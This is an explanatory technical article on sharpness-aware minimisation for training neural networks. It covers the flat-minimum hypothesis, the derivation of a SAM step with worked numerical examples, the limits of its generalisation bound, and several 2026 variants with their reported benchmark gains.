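# Sharpness-aware minimisation: the objective, the reported gains and when it helps

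## Background: training loss, test error and flat minima

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Ordinary training lowers a network's error on the training data at one setting of its adjustable numbers. SAM lowers the worst error among all nearby settings, which is intended to make the network err less on new data. Each training step takes roughly twice as much computation, so users must decide when the improvement justifies the extra computation.

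### Training a network

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for example, turns pixel values into a probability for each possible label. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is on one example. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The training loss L(w) is the average loss over the training set when the weights are w.

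Gradient descent lowers L(w) step by step. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and every step moves the weights a little way downhill. An exact gradient would require a pass through all the training data (an epoch) for a single step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, the mini-batch:

w ← w − η g

Here g is the average gradient over the mini-batch and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Most practitioners add momentum, which replaces g with a running average of recent gradients.

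Adam, the usual alternative, gives each weight its own step size. It divides the running average of a weight's gradients, m, by the square root of the running average of their squares, v, so that a weight with gradients around 10 and a weight with gradients around 0.001 move by similar amounts. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, turned Adam into AdamW by changing its weight decay, a small shrinkage of every weight towards zero at every step:

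w ← w − η m / (√v + ε) − η λ w

The constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the decay; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical value for language models. Under plain SGD, weight decay is equivalent to adding to the loss a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Under Adam the two differ, because the penalty's gradient would be divided along with the rest of the gradient, and weights with large gradients would shrink too little. Moving the decay outside the division reduced Adam's test error by about 15% in relative terms in Loshchilov and Hutter's image experiments. SAM changes the gradient that goes into SGD or AdamW, and the one it is used with is called the base optimiser.

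The learning rate rarely stays constant during training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes the two common schedules, which both begin with a warmup that raises the rate from zero to its peak. The cosine schedule then lowers the rate gradually over the rest of the run, while the warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it at the peak and lowers it only at the end. The loss often drops sharply in that final phase. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) and *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) both compare the loss landscape to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides while still advancing along the floor. When the rate falls, they settle, and the loss drops to reflect the progress they had already made.

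### Equal training loss, unequal test error

Error on data not used in training is what matters in practice, and researchers estimate it on a separate test set. Generalisation is performance on such data, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A classifier that gets 1% of its training images wrong and 6% of its test images wrong has a gap of 5 points.

Two networks can have the same training loss and very different generalisation gaps because the training data do not determine a unique set of weights. A large network has far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples almost perfectly but can make different predictions on new data. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) point out in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that modern networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. A network fitted to such labels has a tiny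 training loss but makes useless predictions.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, produced the effect on a large scale without corrupting any labels. They varied seven training choices, including batch size, learning rate, weight decay and network depth, with three values for each. They trained a network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and stopped when the training loss reached 0.01. Training accuracy was above 99%, yet the generalisation gaps varied widely. Something other than the training loss must explain this variation, and one candidate is the shape of the loss around each solution.

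### Sharpness with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight and its training loss has two minima, both with a value of 0.01. Near a minimum, a smooth loss is approximately a parabola, so shifting the weight by δ raises the loss by about ½cδ², where the curvature c is the second derivative at the minimum. In this example, the curvature is 1 at one minimum and 100 at the other.

| Shift of the weight | Loss near the flat minimum (c = 1) | Loss near the sharp minimum (c = 100) |
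|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01005 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.51 |

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. The informal argument linking it to test error is that test data differ a little from training data, so the test loss is a slightly different curve. If that curve is the training curve shifted sideways by 0.1, the flat minimum has a test loss of 0.015 and the sharp one has a test loss of 0.51. The shift is an assumption, and real test losses may not differ from training losses in this way.

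Curvature also limits the learning rate. At a distance δ from a minimum with curvature c, the slope is cδ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes δ to (1 − ηc)δ. The distance shrinks only if ηc is below 2. With a learning rate above 0.02, the weight therefore moves away from the sharp minimum, but it still converges to the flat one at any rate below 2. So ordinary training already has some bias against very sharp minima, at least while the learning rate is high.

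### Sharpness with many weights

In a network with millions of weights, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, and a small change v in the weights from a minimum raises the loss by about ½vᵀHv. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction.

Work on SAM often summarises H by its largest eigenvalue or its trace. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction, so the worst change of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ²λ_max. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and a change of length ρ in a random direction raises the loss on average by about ρ²/(2d) times the trace, where d is the number of weights. The two measures can rank minima differently. For example, a minimum with curvatures of 100 and 0 has a larger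 λ_max than one with curvatures of 60 and 60 (100 against 60) but a smaller trace (100 against 120). Saying that one network is "flatter" than another is therefore incomplete without specifying the measure.

In real networks, the loss curves sharply in only a few directions. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) computed an approximate Hessian for a small network with 7,861 weights and found that most eigenvalues were close to zero, about ten stood out, and the largest was 95.6. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) found a similar pattern in VGG11, an image network with 28 million weights, where the number of outlying eigenvalues roughly matched the number of classes. Some eigenvalues remained negative after hundreds of epochs, so the loss still curved downwards in some directions. The point that training had reached was therefore not a true minimum,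 although it is convenient to call it one.

The Hessian for VGG11 would have nearly 800 trillion entries, so software multiplies it by chosen vectors without ever building the matrix. Repeated multiplication turns a random vector towards the direction of greatest curvature, which gives λ_max, and averaging over random vectors gives an estimate of the trace. The library *PyHessian* (2019) works this way. This still takes a lot of computation, and according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026), most studies stayed at around 10 million weights. Kalra and colleagues measured how far the weights can move along the training update before the loss starts to rise. The measurement takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and it let them follow curvature in language models of up to 7 billion weights.

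At a constant learning rate η, λ_max tends to climb during training until it reaches about 2/η, the limit in the one-weight example, and then hovers there. (Adam shows the same pattern for a rescaled curvature with a different limit.) When the learning rate decays, the limit rises and λ_max climbs again. A network's final sharpness therefore depends on its learning-rate schedule as well as its optimiser, which matters for any comparison of optimisers.

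### Where the flat-minimum hypothesis came from

The flat-minimum hypothesis, which motivated SAM in 2020, is that minima with low sharpness generalise better. It is not settled, and Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that techniques for improving generalisation, including SAM, often lead to sharper minima, and that sharper minima can coincide with better generalisation.

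Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings in which the error stays approximately constant. They argued that a network at a flat minimum has a shorter description, because a weight that can change without harm can be written with fewer digits. Suppose that in the one-weight example a rise in loss of 0.005 is acceptable. The weight can then be off by 0.1 in either direction at the flat minimum, and by 0.01 at the sharp one. If the weight lies between −1 and 1, specifying it to that precision means choosing among ten intervals in the first case and a hundred in the second, which takes 3.3 bits and 6.6 bits respectively. Under the minimum description length principle, a model that takes fewer bits to describe is simpler and so generalises better.

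They built an algorithm on this idea, flat minimum search, which adds an estimate of the number of bits to the training error and reduces the sum by gradient descent. In one test, they used 200 noisy training points on a task where no method can achieve an error rate below 9.27%. Ten conventionally trained networks finished 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, compared with 0 to 0.25 points for ten networks trained with flat minimum search. The improvement is clear, but the networks were small, with only twenty hidden units.

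Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, applied the idea to large-batch training, which lets many processors share the work of a step but produced networks that did worse on test data. They trained six networks with Adam, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. To measure sharpness, they let every weight move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1), searched for the highest loss within these limits, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

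| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
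| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Large-batch training reached sharper minima and had lower test accuracy than small-batch training in every row. The loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5% of directions, which is consistent with a few outlying eigenvalues. Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to gradient noise, which is strong enough to push the weights out of sharp minima when batches are small but not when they are large.

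This is weaker evidence that sharpness causes poor generalisation than it first appears, because the rise in sharpness does not track the loss of accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 160-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network lost 3 points with a ninefold rise. The results with data augmentation fit the hypothesis even less well. When Keskar and colleagues trained on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images, the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% accuracy with large batches, even though its sharpness was still 271, compared with 63.1% with small batches.

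A rival explanation for the gap was that large-batch runs take far fewer steps per epoch. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposed longer training as the remedy. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes work in which adjusting the number of updates eliminated the gap, and work in which a larger learning rate with warmup preserved accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection for batches of up to 8,192 images. In an appendix, Keskar and colleagues wrote down the problem of minimising the highest loss within a small distance of the weights, which is essentially the SAM objective, but set it aside because each step would take too much computation.

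Jiang and colleagues then tested whether sharpness predicts the generalisation gap when many training choices vary at once. They computed 40 candidate measures for their networks and scored each with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a measure ranks the networks exactly as their gaps do, −1 if it reverses the order, and 0 if there is no relation. A measure of worst-case sharpness scored highest, at 0.484, which corresponds to putting about 74 of every 100 pairs of networks in the right order. It is based on the most harmful change to the weights, and each weight may change in proportion to its size because measured sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. A simpler version of worst-case sharpness scored 0.400, and the overall size of the weights scored 0.073.

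A measure can have a high τ just because it tracks one influential choice, such as depth. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in a single choice and averaged the results, which gave the same measure a score of 0.516. Its scores for individual choices varied widely, from 0.824 for depth to 0.148 for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. All the networks were fairly small convolutional classifiers, trained on two image datasets without data augmentation.

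Foret and colleagues cited this ranking as a reason to penalise sharpness during training. But it is a correlation across trained networks, and does not show whether reducing sharpness would also reduce the gap. The ranking was also less reliable than the averages suggested. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues in each experimental setting separately, and found that each measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one setting.

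## The SAM objective and how one training step is computed

### The objective

Foret and colleagues turned the flat-minimum hypothesis into a training method by minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights w:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

The perturbation ε is a small change to all the weights at once, and its length ‖ε‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. SAM adds one setting, the radius ρ, to those of the base optimiser. The usual penalty on the squared size of the weights stays outside the maximum and works as in ordinary training.

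Adding and subtracting L(w) splits the objective into two parts:

max L(w + ε) = L(w) + [ max L(w + ε) − L(w) ]

The bracketed term is the sharpness at w, measured as the largest rise in loss within the radius. Minimising this term alone would be useless, because the loss can be flat but high. In the earlier one-weight example, the two minima have equal loss, but with ρ = 0.1 the SAM objective is 0.015 at the flat one and 0.51 at the sharp one.

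Minimising this objective exactly would require searching for the worst nearby point at every training step, an obstacle that had deterred Keskar and colleagues. In practice, SAM replaces the search with a single calculation.

### From the objective to a training step

Write g for the gradient of the loss at w. Close to w, the loss is approximately linear:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + gᵀε

Among all perturbations of length ρ, the one that raises this linear approximation most points straight along the gradient:

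ε̂ = ρ g / ‖g‖

Dividing by ‖g‖ keeps the perturbation's length at ρ, whatever the size of the gradient. The linear approximation to the worst-case loss is therefore L(w) + ρ‖g‖.

The next task is to find the gradient of L(w + ε̂). Because ε̂ itself depends on w, the chain rule gives two terms:

∇L(w + ε̂) + (dε̂/dw)ᵀ ∇L(w + ε̂)

In both terms, ∇L(w + ε̂) is the ordinary gradient of the loss, evaluated at the perturbed point. The second term also involves the Hessian, because ε̂ is computed from a gradient and differentiating it gives second derivatives. Software can compute this term without forming the whole matrix, but this takes extra time, and Foret and colleagues dropped the term, leaving only the gradient at the perturbed point.

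Dropping the term has some justification, because it would be zero if ε̂ were the exact worst perturbation and the only one. In that case, by Danskin's theorem, a standard result about min-max problems, the gradient at the perturbed point would equal the gradient of the worst-case loss. A small change in w also moves the worst perturbation, but because that perturbation maximises the loss, its movement does not change the loss to first order.

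With SGD as the base optimiser, one step of SAM goes as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch and compute the gradient g of its loss at the current weights w.
2. Compute the perturbation ε̂ = ρ g / ‖g‖ and move the weights to w + ε̂.
3. Compute the gradient of the same mini-batch's loss at w + ε̂. Call it g_SAM.
4. Return to the original weights and update them: w ← w − η g_SAM.

Step 2 moves the weights uphill temporarily, only to compute the gradient at a nearby point of higher loss. With momentum or AdamW, g_SAM replaces the ordinary gradient and the rest of the optimiser stays the same.

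Steps 1 and 3 each need a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. An ordinary step needs only one of each, so SAM roughly doubles the computation. The two gradients cannot be computed in parallel, because the weights at which the second is computed depend on the first. When several processors share a mini-batch, each can compute its own perturbation from its own examples, which changes the objective to the average sharpness over small groups of examples (m-sharpness).

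Foret and colleagues chose ρ by trying six values between 0.01 and 0.5 on held-out training images. They found 0.05 to be a solid default.

### One step by hand

Take a loss with two weights, one steep direction and one gentle direction:

L(x, y) = (10x² + y²) / 2

The curvature is 10 along x and 1 along y. At the point (0.1, 1), the loss is 0.55 and the gradient (10x, y) is (1, 1). Plain gradient descent therefore moves both weights by the same amount, although y is ten times as far as x from the minimum at (0, 0).

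The gradient has length √2, so with ρ = 0.1 the perturbation is 0.1 × (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.071, 0.071). The perturbed point is about (0.171, 1.071), and the gradient there is about (1.71, 1.07). The perturbation moves both weights equally, but the slope along x grows ten times as much as the slope along y because the curvature along x is ten times as large. With a learning rate of 0.05, a plain step goes to (0.05, 0.95) and a SAM step goes to about (0.015, 0.946). The SAM step covers about 85% of the distance to the minimum in the steep direction, compared with 50% for the plain step, while progress in the gentle direction barely changes.

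This example is small enough to solve the inner maximum exactly, which gives a check on both approximations.

| Gradient | Along x (steep) | Along y (gentle) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient at (0.1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SAM gradient | 1.71 | 1.07 | 1.59 |
| SAM gradient with the second-order term kept | 1.93 | 1.05 | 1.84 |
| Exact gradient of the worst-case loss | 1.87 | 1.05 | 1.79 |

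The usual SAM gradient undercorrects the steep direction somewhat, and keeping the second-order term overcorrects it slightly. The perturbation also slightly misses the worst point on the circle. It raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.719, while the worst point has a loss of 0.725 and lies at about 29° from the x-axis instead of 45°. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) notes that the usual perturbation is optimal for the linear approximation to the loss, but generally not once curvature is included.

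### SAM as a penalty on the gradient norm

The SAM gradient in the example is the plain gradient plus a correction of (0.71, 0.07), which is the Hessian multiplied by the perturbation. For any smooth loss and a small ρ, the same holds approximately:

g_SAM ≈ g + ρ H g / ‖g‖

The vector H g / ‖g‖ is the gradient of ‖g‖, the length of the gradient. To first order in ρ, then, a SAM step is an ordinary gradient step on a different loss:

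L(w) + ρ ‖∇L(w)‖

To first order in the radius ρ, SAM adds a penalty on the gradient norm with weight ρ, which matches the linear approximation to the worst-case loss, L(w) + ρ‖g‖. SAM drops a second-order term when computing the gradient, but this does not change the result at first order because the leading part of that term cancels.

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, came to SAM from the opposite direction. They began with a penalty λ‖∇L(w)‖ and needed its gradient without computing the Hessian. Their solution was to take a second gradient at a distance r along the first one and use the difference between the two:

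(1 − λ/r) g + (λ/r) ∇L(w + r g/‖g‖)

When λ = r, the first term disappears and the formula is SAM. The best penalty strength need not equal the best distance for estimating the penalty, and Zhao and colleagues tuned the two separately. For WideResNet-28-10, an image classification network, the test error on CIFAR-100 was 18.99% with SGD, 16.53% with SAM and 16.02% with the separate settings. The corresponding errors on CIFAR-10 were 3.53%, 2.78% and 2.52%. SAM alone gave most of the improvement over SGD, and the rest required a search over a second hyperparameter.

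The penalty view leaves a puzzle. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so a penalty on its length cannot distinguish a flat minimum from a sharp one by its value there. Curvature enters the objective through the next term of the expansion. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) uses that expansion to bound the objective by the largest eigenvalue. With the factor of one half written out, the bound is approximately

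L(w) + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² λ_max

At a minimum the gradient term is zero, which leaves only the loss and curvature terms, so the objective is lower at the flatter of two minima with equal loss. Away from a minimum the gradient term usually dominates. In the worked example, it accounts for 0.141 of the 0.169 rise in loss at the perturbed point, and curvature accounts for the other 0.028.

### Tests of the approximations

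In an appendix, Foret and colleagues tested a better approximation to the worst-case loss and found that, on the whole, it did not improve the results. An improvement would be expected if SAM works because it minimises that loss.

Foret and colleagues restored the second-order term when training a small WideResNet on CIFAR-10. During the first half of training, the updates with and without the term pointed in almost the same direction, but they diverged as training approached convergence. The network trained without the term reached a lower test error, for reasons Foret and colleagues called "quite unclear".

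One possible explanation involves the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The common choice, ReLU, outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a kink. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined and software sets it to zero. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) showed that part of the Hessian depends on this second derivative. An explicit calculation with the Hessian therefore misses the effect of a weight change that pushes a unit across its kink.

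Dauphin and colleagues trained networks with an explicit penalty on the gradient norm, once with ReLU and once with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. Without the penalty, both versions of ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty grew to 0.1, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU. They then gave ReLU an artificial second derivative and removed GELU's, leaving the functions unchanged, and found that whether the penalty helped depended on the second derivative. The usual SAM step does not need this derivative because it compares gradients at two points a finite distance apart, and ReLU units can cross their kinks in between. This fits the result of Foret and colleagues, although these experiments tested gradient penalties and did not repeat the original comparison.

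The next test replaced the single uphill move with several smaller ones, recomputing the gradient each time. This follows the curve of the loss and should end nearer to the worst point. Foret and colleagues ran each version 20 times with a WideResNet. Tiwary and Aananth (2024) later repeated the CIFAR-10 part in *1st-Order Magic*, measuring every network's sharpness with a single uphill move.

| Uphill moves per step | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 | Sharpness on CIFAR-10, measured with as many moves as in training | Sharpness on CIFAR-10, measured with one move (× 1,000) |
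|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77% | 16.72% | 0.17 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.76% | 16.59% | 0.82 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 2.73% | 16.62% | 1.49 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 2.77% | 16.60% | 2.26 | 9.2 |

The first three columns of results come from Foret and colleagues and the last from Tiwary and Aananth, so the two sharpness columns are on different scales. CIFAR-10 error stayed near 2.75% throughout. On CIFAR-100, extra moves reduced the error by about 0.1 points. This reduction was statistically significant, but small given that it took up to three times the computation of ordinary SAM.

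The steep rise in the first sharpness column comes mostly from how sharpness is measured, because a search with five moves finds higher points than a search with one. Tiwary and Aananth's common measure removes this effect, and single-move SAM still has the lowest sharpness. However, this measure favours single-move SAM, which trains against exactly this quantity. The differences are also not reliable, because each entry has an uncertainty of around 3.

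The single move can be a poor approximation, depending on the network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared it with a search of 100 moves. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without SAM, the longer search found up to ten times as much sharpness when they computed it over groups of 1,024 examples. Yet training with ten moves instead of one brought no noticeable improvement, and on CIFAR-10 it only shifted the best radius ρ from 0.1 to 0.05. They suggest that a more accurate search makes the same radius effectively larger, and that the second-order term may do harm for the same reason. If so, a fair comparison must retune ρ for each version.

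Foret and colleagues also tried measuring the perturbation with the maximum norm, under which every weight moves by the same amount ρ, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The Euclidean norm gave better accuracy in their one test, a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. They did not try the norm that sums the absolute changes, because the worst perturbation would then alter only one weight.

In the same test, they replaced the perturbation along the gradient with a random one of the same length, which gave lower accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found only a marginal benefit from random perturbations, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Tiwary and Aananth reported a larger benefit for WideResNet-28-10. With random perturbations, it reached 96.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.5% for SGD and 97.3% for SAM, and 82.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.2% and 83.5%.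 But they ran only the random version themselves and took the SGD and SAM figures from Foret and colleagues, so the differences in accuracy may come partly from differences in the training set-up.

WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million weights, so a random perturbation of length 0.05 changes a typical weight by less than 0.00001. It is also almost perpendicular to the gradient and to the few directions of high curvature, so the loss hardly changes. The direction of the SAM perturbation therefore matters much more than its length alone would suggest.

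### The generalisation bound

Foret and colleagues motivated the objective with a theorem that bounds the loss on new data. It belongs to the PAC-Bayes family, which bounds the average loss of a random cloud of models instead of the loss of a single one. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of weights and L_new(w) the expected loss on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

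L_new(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + √( [ k ln(1 + a ‖w‖²/ρ²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + c ] / (n − 1) )

Here a = (1 + √(ln n / k))², which is very close to 1 for a large network, and c grows only logarithmically with n and k. The theorem also assumes that adding random noise to the weights does not lower the expected loss on new data. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold for a trained network but not for arbitrary weights.

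The maximum on the right is the SAM objective. A larger ρ raises this maximum and lowers the square-root term. The square root grows with the size of the weights, much like weight decay, and Foret and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary penalty λ‖w‖². The bound is an appealing motivation for SAM, but it is informative only if it is lower than the limit already known. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 adds no information.

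The proof itself gives the condition for this. The bound exceeds 1 whenever

‖w‖² > ρ² (e^(4n/k) − 1)

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have n = 50,000 training images, and WideResNet-28-10 has k = 36.5 million parameters, so 4n/k is about 0.0055 and the square root of e^0.0055 − 1 is about 0.074. The bound is vacuous unless the norm of the weight vector is less than 0.074ρ, which is 0.0037 when ρ = 0.05.

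No useful network of this kind comes close to meeting the limit. If a typical weight had a size of only 0.01, the vector of 36.5 million weights would have a length of about 60, which is about 16,000 times the limit. The square root in the bound would then be around 100, but the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1. The theorem, though true, therefore guarantees nothing about the networks in the experiments.

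An empty bound can still be useful if it ranks methods correctly, so the way the proof reaches the maximum also matters. It proceeds in three stages:

1. Surround w with a cloud of random perturbations and bound the cloud's average loss on new data by its average loss on the training data, plus a term for the size of the weights.
2. Use the assumption about noise to replace the average loss on new data with the loss at w itself.
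3. Choose the cloud small enough that nearly all of it lies within a distance ρ of w, and replace its average training loss with the maximum within that distance.

The last stage only weakens the bound, since a maximum is never below an average. Andriushchenko and Flammarion object that the theory therefore supports training with random perturbations at least as strongly as it supports SAM. In their experiments, random perturbations helped only marginally, and computing the worst-case perturbation over the whole training set, as in the theorem, brought no substantial improvement either. Taking the maximum separately for groups of 128 examples did help. The bound does not explain SAM's success, because it is loosest when extended to this version, which worked best of the three.

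### Changes to the step in 2026

Several papers from 2026 re-examine the gap between the SAM objective and the practical training step. In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) start by noting that SAM, oddly, computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another. A gradient from a distant point would be useless for updating w, so they asked why the gradient from this particular nearby point is useful.

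In a plot of the loss around the weights of a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-100, the gradient from the perturbed point, drawn as an arrow starting at w, pointed closer to the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the gradient at w did. A SAM step therefore moves the weights more directly away from the nearby maximum. The same happens in the worked example, where the worst point lies at 29°, the SAM gradient at 32° and the plain gradient at 45°. This also fits Danskin's theorem. At the exact worst point on the edge of the neighbourhood, the gradient points directly away from w, so moving the weights directly away from that point is the same as descending along the exact gradient of the worst-case loss.

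The plots also showed that the approximation is often rough and that its quality varies during training. With several uphill moves, the path can curve so far that the final gradient no longer gives the direction from w to the maximum. Chen and Zhou illustrated this on a two-dimensional test function and proposed it as the reason extra moves fail to help.

XSAM explicitly searches for the direction in which the loss around w is highest. It starts from the direction of the perturbation and rotates towards, then past, the direction of the gradient at the perturbed point. It evaluates the loss at 20 to 40 angles, at a fixed distance from w, and then updates the weights directly away from the highest value. In the worked example, the best angle is about 1.2 times the angle from the plain gradient to the SAM gradient. Evaluating the loss needs no backward pass, and XSAM repeats the search only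 once per epoch because the best angle changes slowly. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 hours with SAM.

XSAM was more accurate than SAM in all nine combinations of three networks and three image datasets, by between 0.15 and 1.0 percentage points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy was 77.04% with SAM and 77.22% with XSAM. With four uphill moves instead of one, SAM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.93% to 80.65%, while XSAM's stayed at about 81.3%. A step that is more faithful to the SAM objective can therefore improve accuracy, but by much less than switching from SGD to SAM, which raised the same network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.55% to 80.93%.

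Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, change the length of the perturbation instead of the direction of the update. They object that the gradient term ρ‖g‖ dominates the objective for most of training, although flatness is a matter of curvature. Their method, LE-SAM, fixes the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts, σ, and works out the radius from it:

ρ_t = σ / ‖g‖

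The radius is then large where the slope is gentle and small where it is steep. An upper limit on the radius helps keep it stable, as does gradually reducing σ to zero over the last epochs. Each step still takes two gradient computations.

LE-SAM still penalises the gradient norm, so the algebra does not fully support Wang and colleagues' argument that making the first-order rise constant removes the norm from the training signal. Like SAM, LE-SAM treats the perturbation as fixed when it computes the second gradient, so the update is still approximately g + ρ_t H g / ‖g‖. With ρ_t = σ/‖g‖, this is the gradient of L(w) + σ ln‖g‖. Because the penalty is on the logarithm of the norm, the pressure to reduce the norm stays strong when the gradient is already small.

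LE-SAM's reported gains over SAM are larger than XSAM's. On CIFAR-100, LE-SAM improved on SAM by 1.34 points with ResNet-18, 1.49 with WideResNet-28-10 and 1.45 with PyramidNet-110. The gains were 0.08 to 0.33 points on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet they were 0.71 points for ResNet-50 and 0.77 for ResNet-101. The largest eigenvalue and the trace were also lower for the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with LE-SAM than for the one trained with SAM.

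In *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler change called EISAM, which takes a plain gradient step and then a SAM step from the new position. EISAM reuses the original gradient for the perturbation, so it still computes only two gradients in total. The combined update mixes a plain gradient with a SAM gradient, as in the method of Zhao and colleagues. Fu and colleagues report that EISAM is more accurate than SAM and less sensitive to the radius.

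Differences between experimental set-ups are large enough to make these comparisons less reliable. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, ordinary SAM reached 80.93% accuracy in Chen and Zhou's experiments and 80.17% in Wang and colleagues'. This 0.76-point difference is more than twice XSAM's gain over SAM on the same task and more than half of LE-SAM's. Both new methods also add settings to tune, including the search distance in XSAM and the loss budget and radius limit in LE-SAM.

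## How repeated SAM steps reach flatter regions

A single SAM step differs only slightly from a plain gradient step. SAM's effect on flatness builds up over hundreds or thousands of steps, many of them when the training loss is already low. During this phase, with a fixed radius, the weights jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other instead of settling at a minimum. Each jump also moves them slightly towards a part of the valley with gentler sides.

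### Bouncing across a minimum

Take a loss with a single weight and curvature λ, L(w) = λw²/2. SAM moves the weight uphill by ρ, away from zero, and uses the slope at that point. For a positive w, one step is therefore

w ← w − ηλ(w + ρ)

For a negative w, the bracket contains w − ρ. However close w is to the minimum, the slope at the perturbed point is at least λρ in size, so every step has a length of at least ηλρ. A weight very near the minimum must overshoot it. Eventually the weight alternates between two points, and setting the new weight equal to minus the old one gives their position:

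w = ± ηλρ / (2 − ηλ)

With η = 0.05, λ = 10 and ρ = 0.05, this is 0.025/1.5, or about 0.017. Starting from 0.1, SAM comes close to this cycle within a few steps:

| Step | Weight with plain gradient descent | Weight with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.025 | −0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | −0.0156 |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.0172 |
| 6 | 0.0016 | −0.0164 |

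The loss on this cycle is only 0.0014, but the bounce widens quickly as curvature increases. At λ = 30, the weight alternates between −0.15 and 0.15 and the loss stays at 0.34.

With several weights, the bounce is along the steepest direction. Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proved this for quadratic losses and almost every random starting point when η is below 1/(2λ_max). Wen and colleagues proved it for any η below 1/λ_max, which covers the example above.

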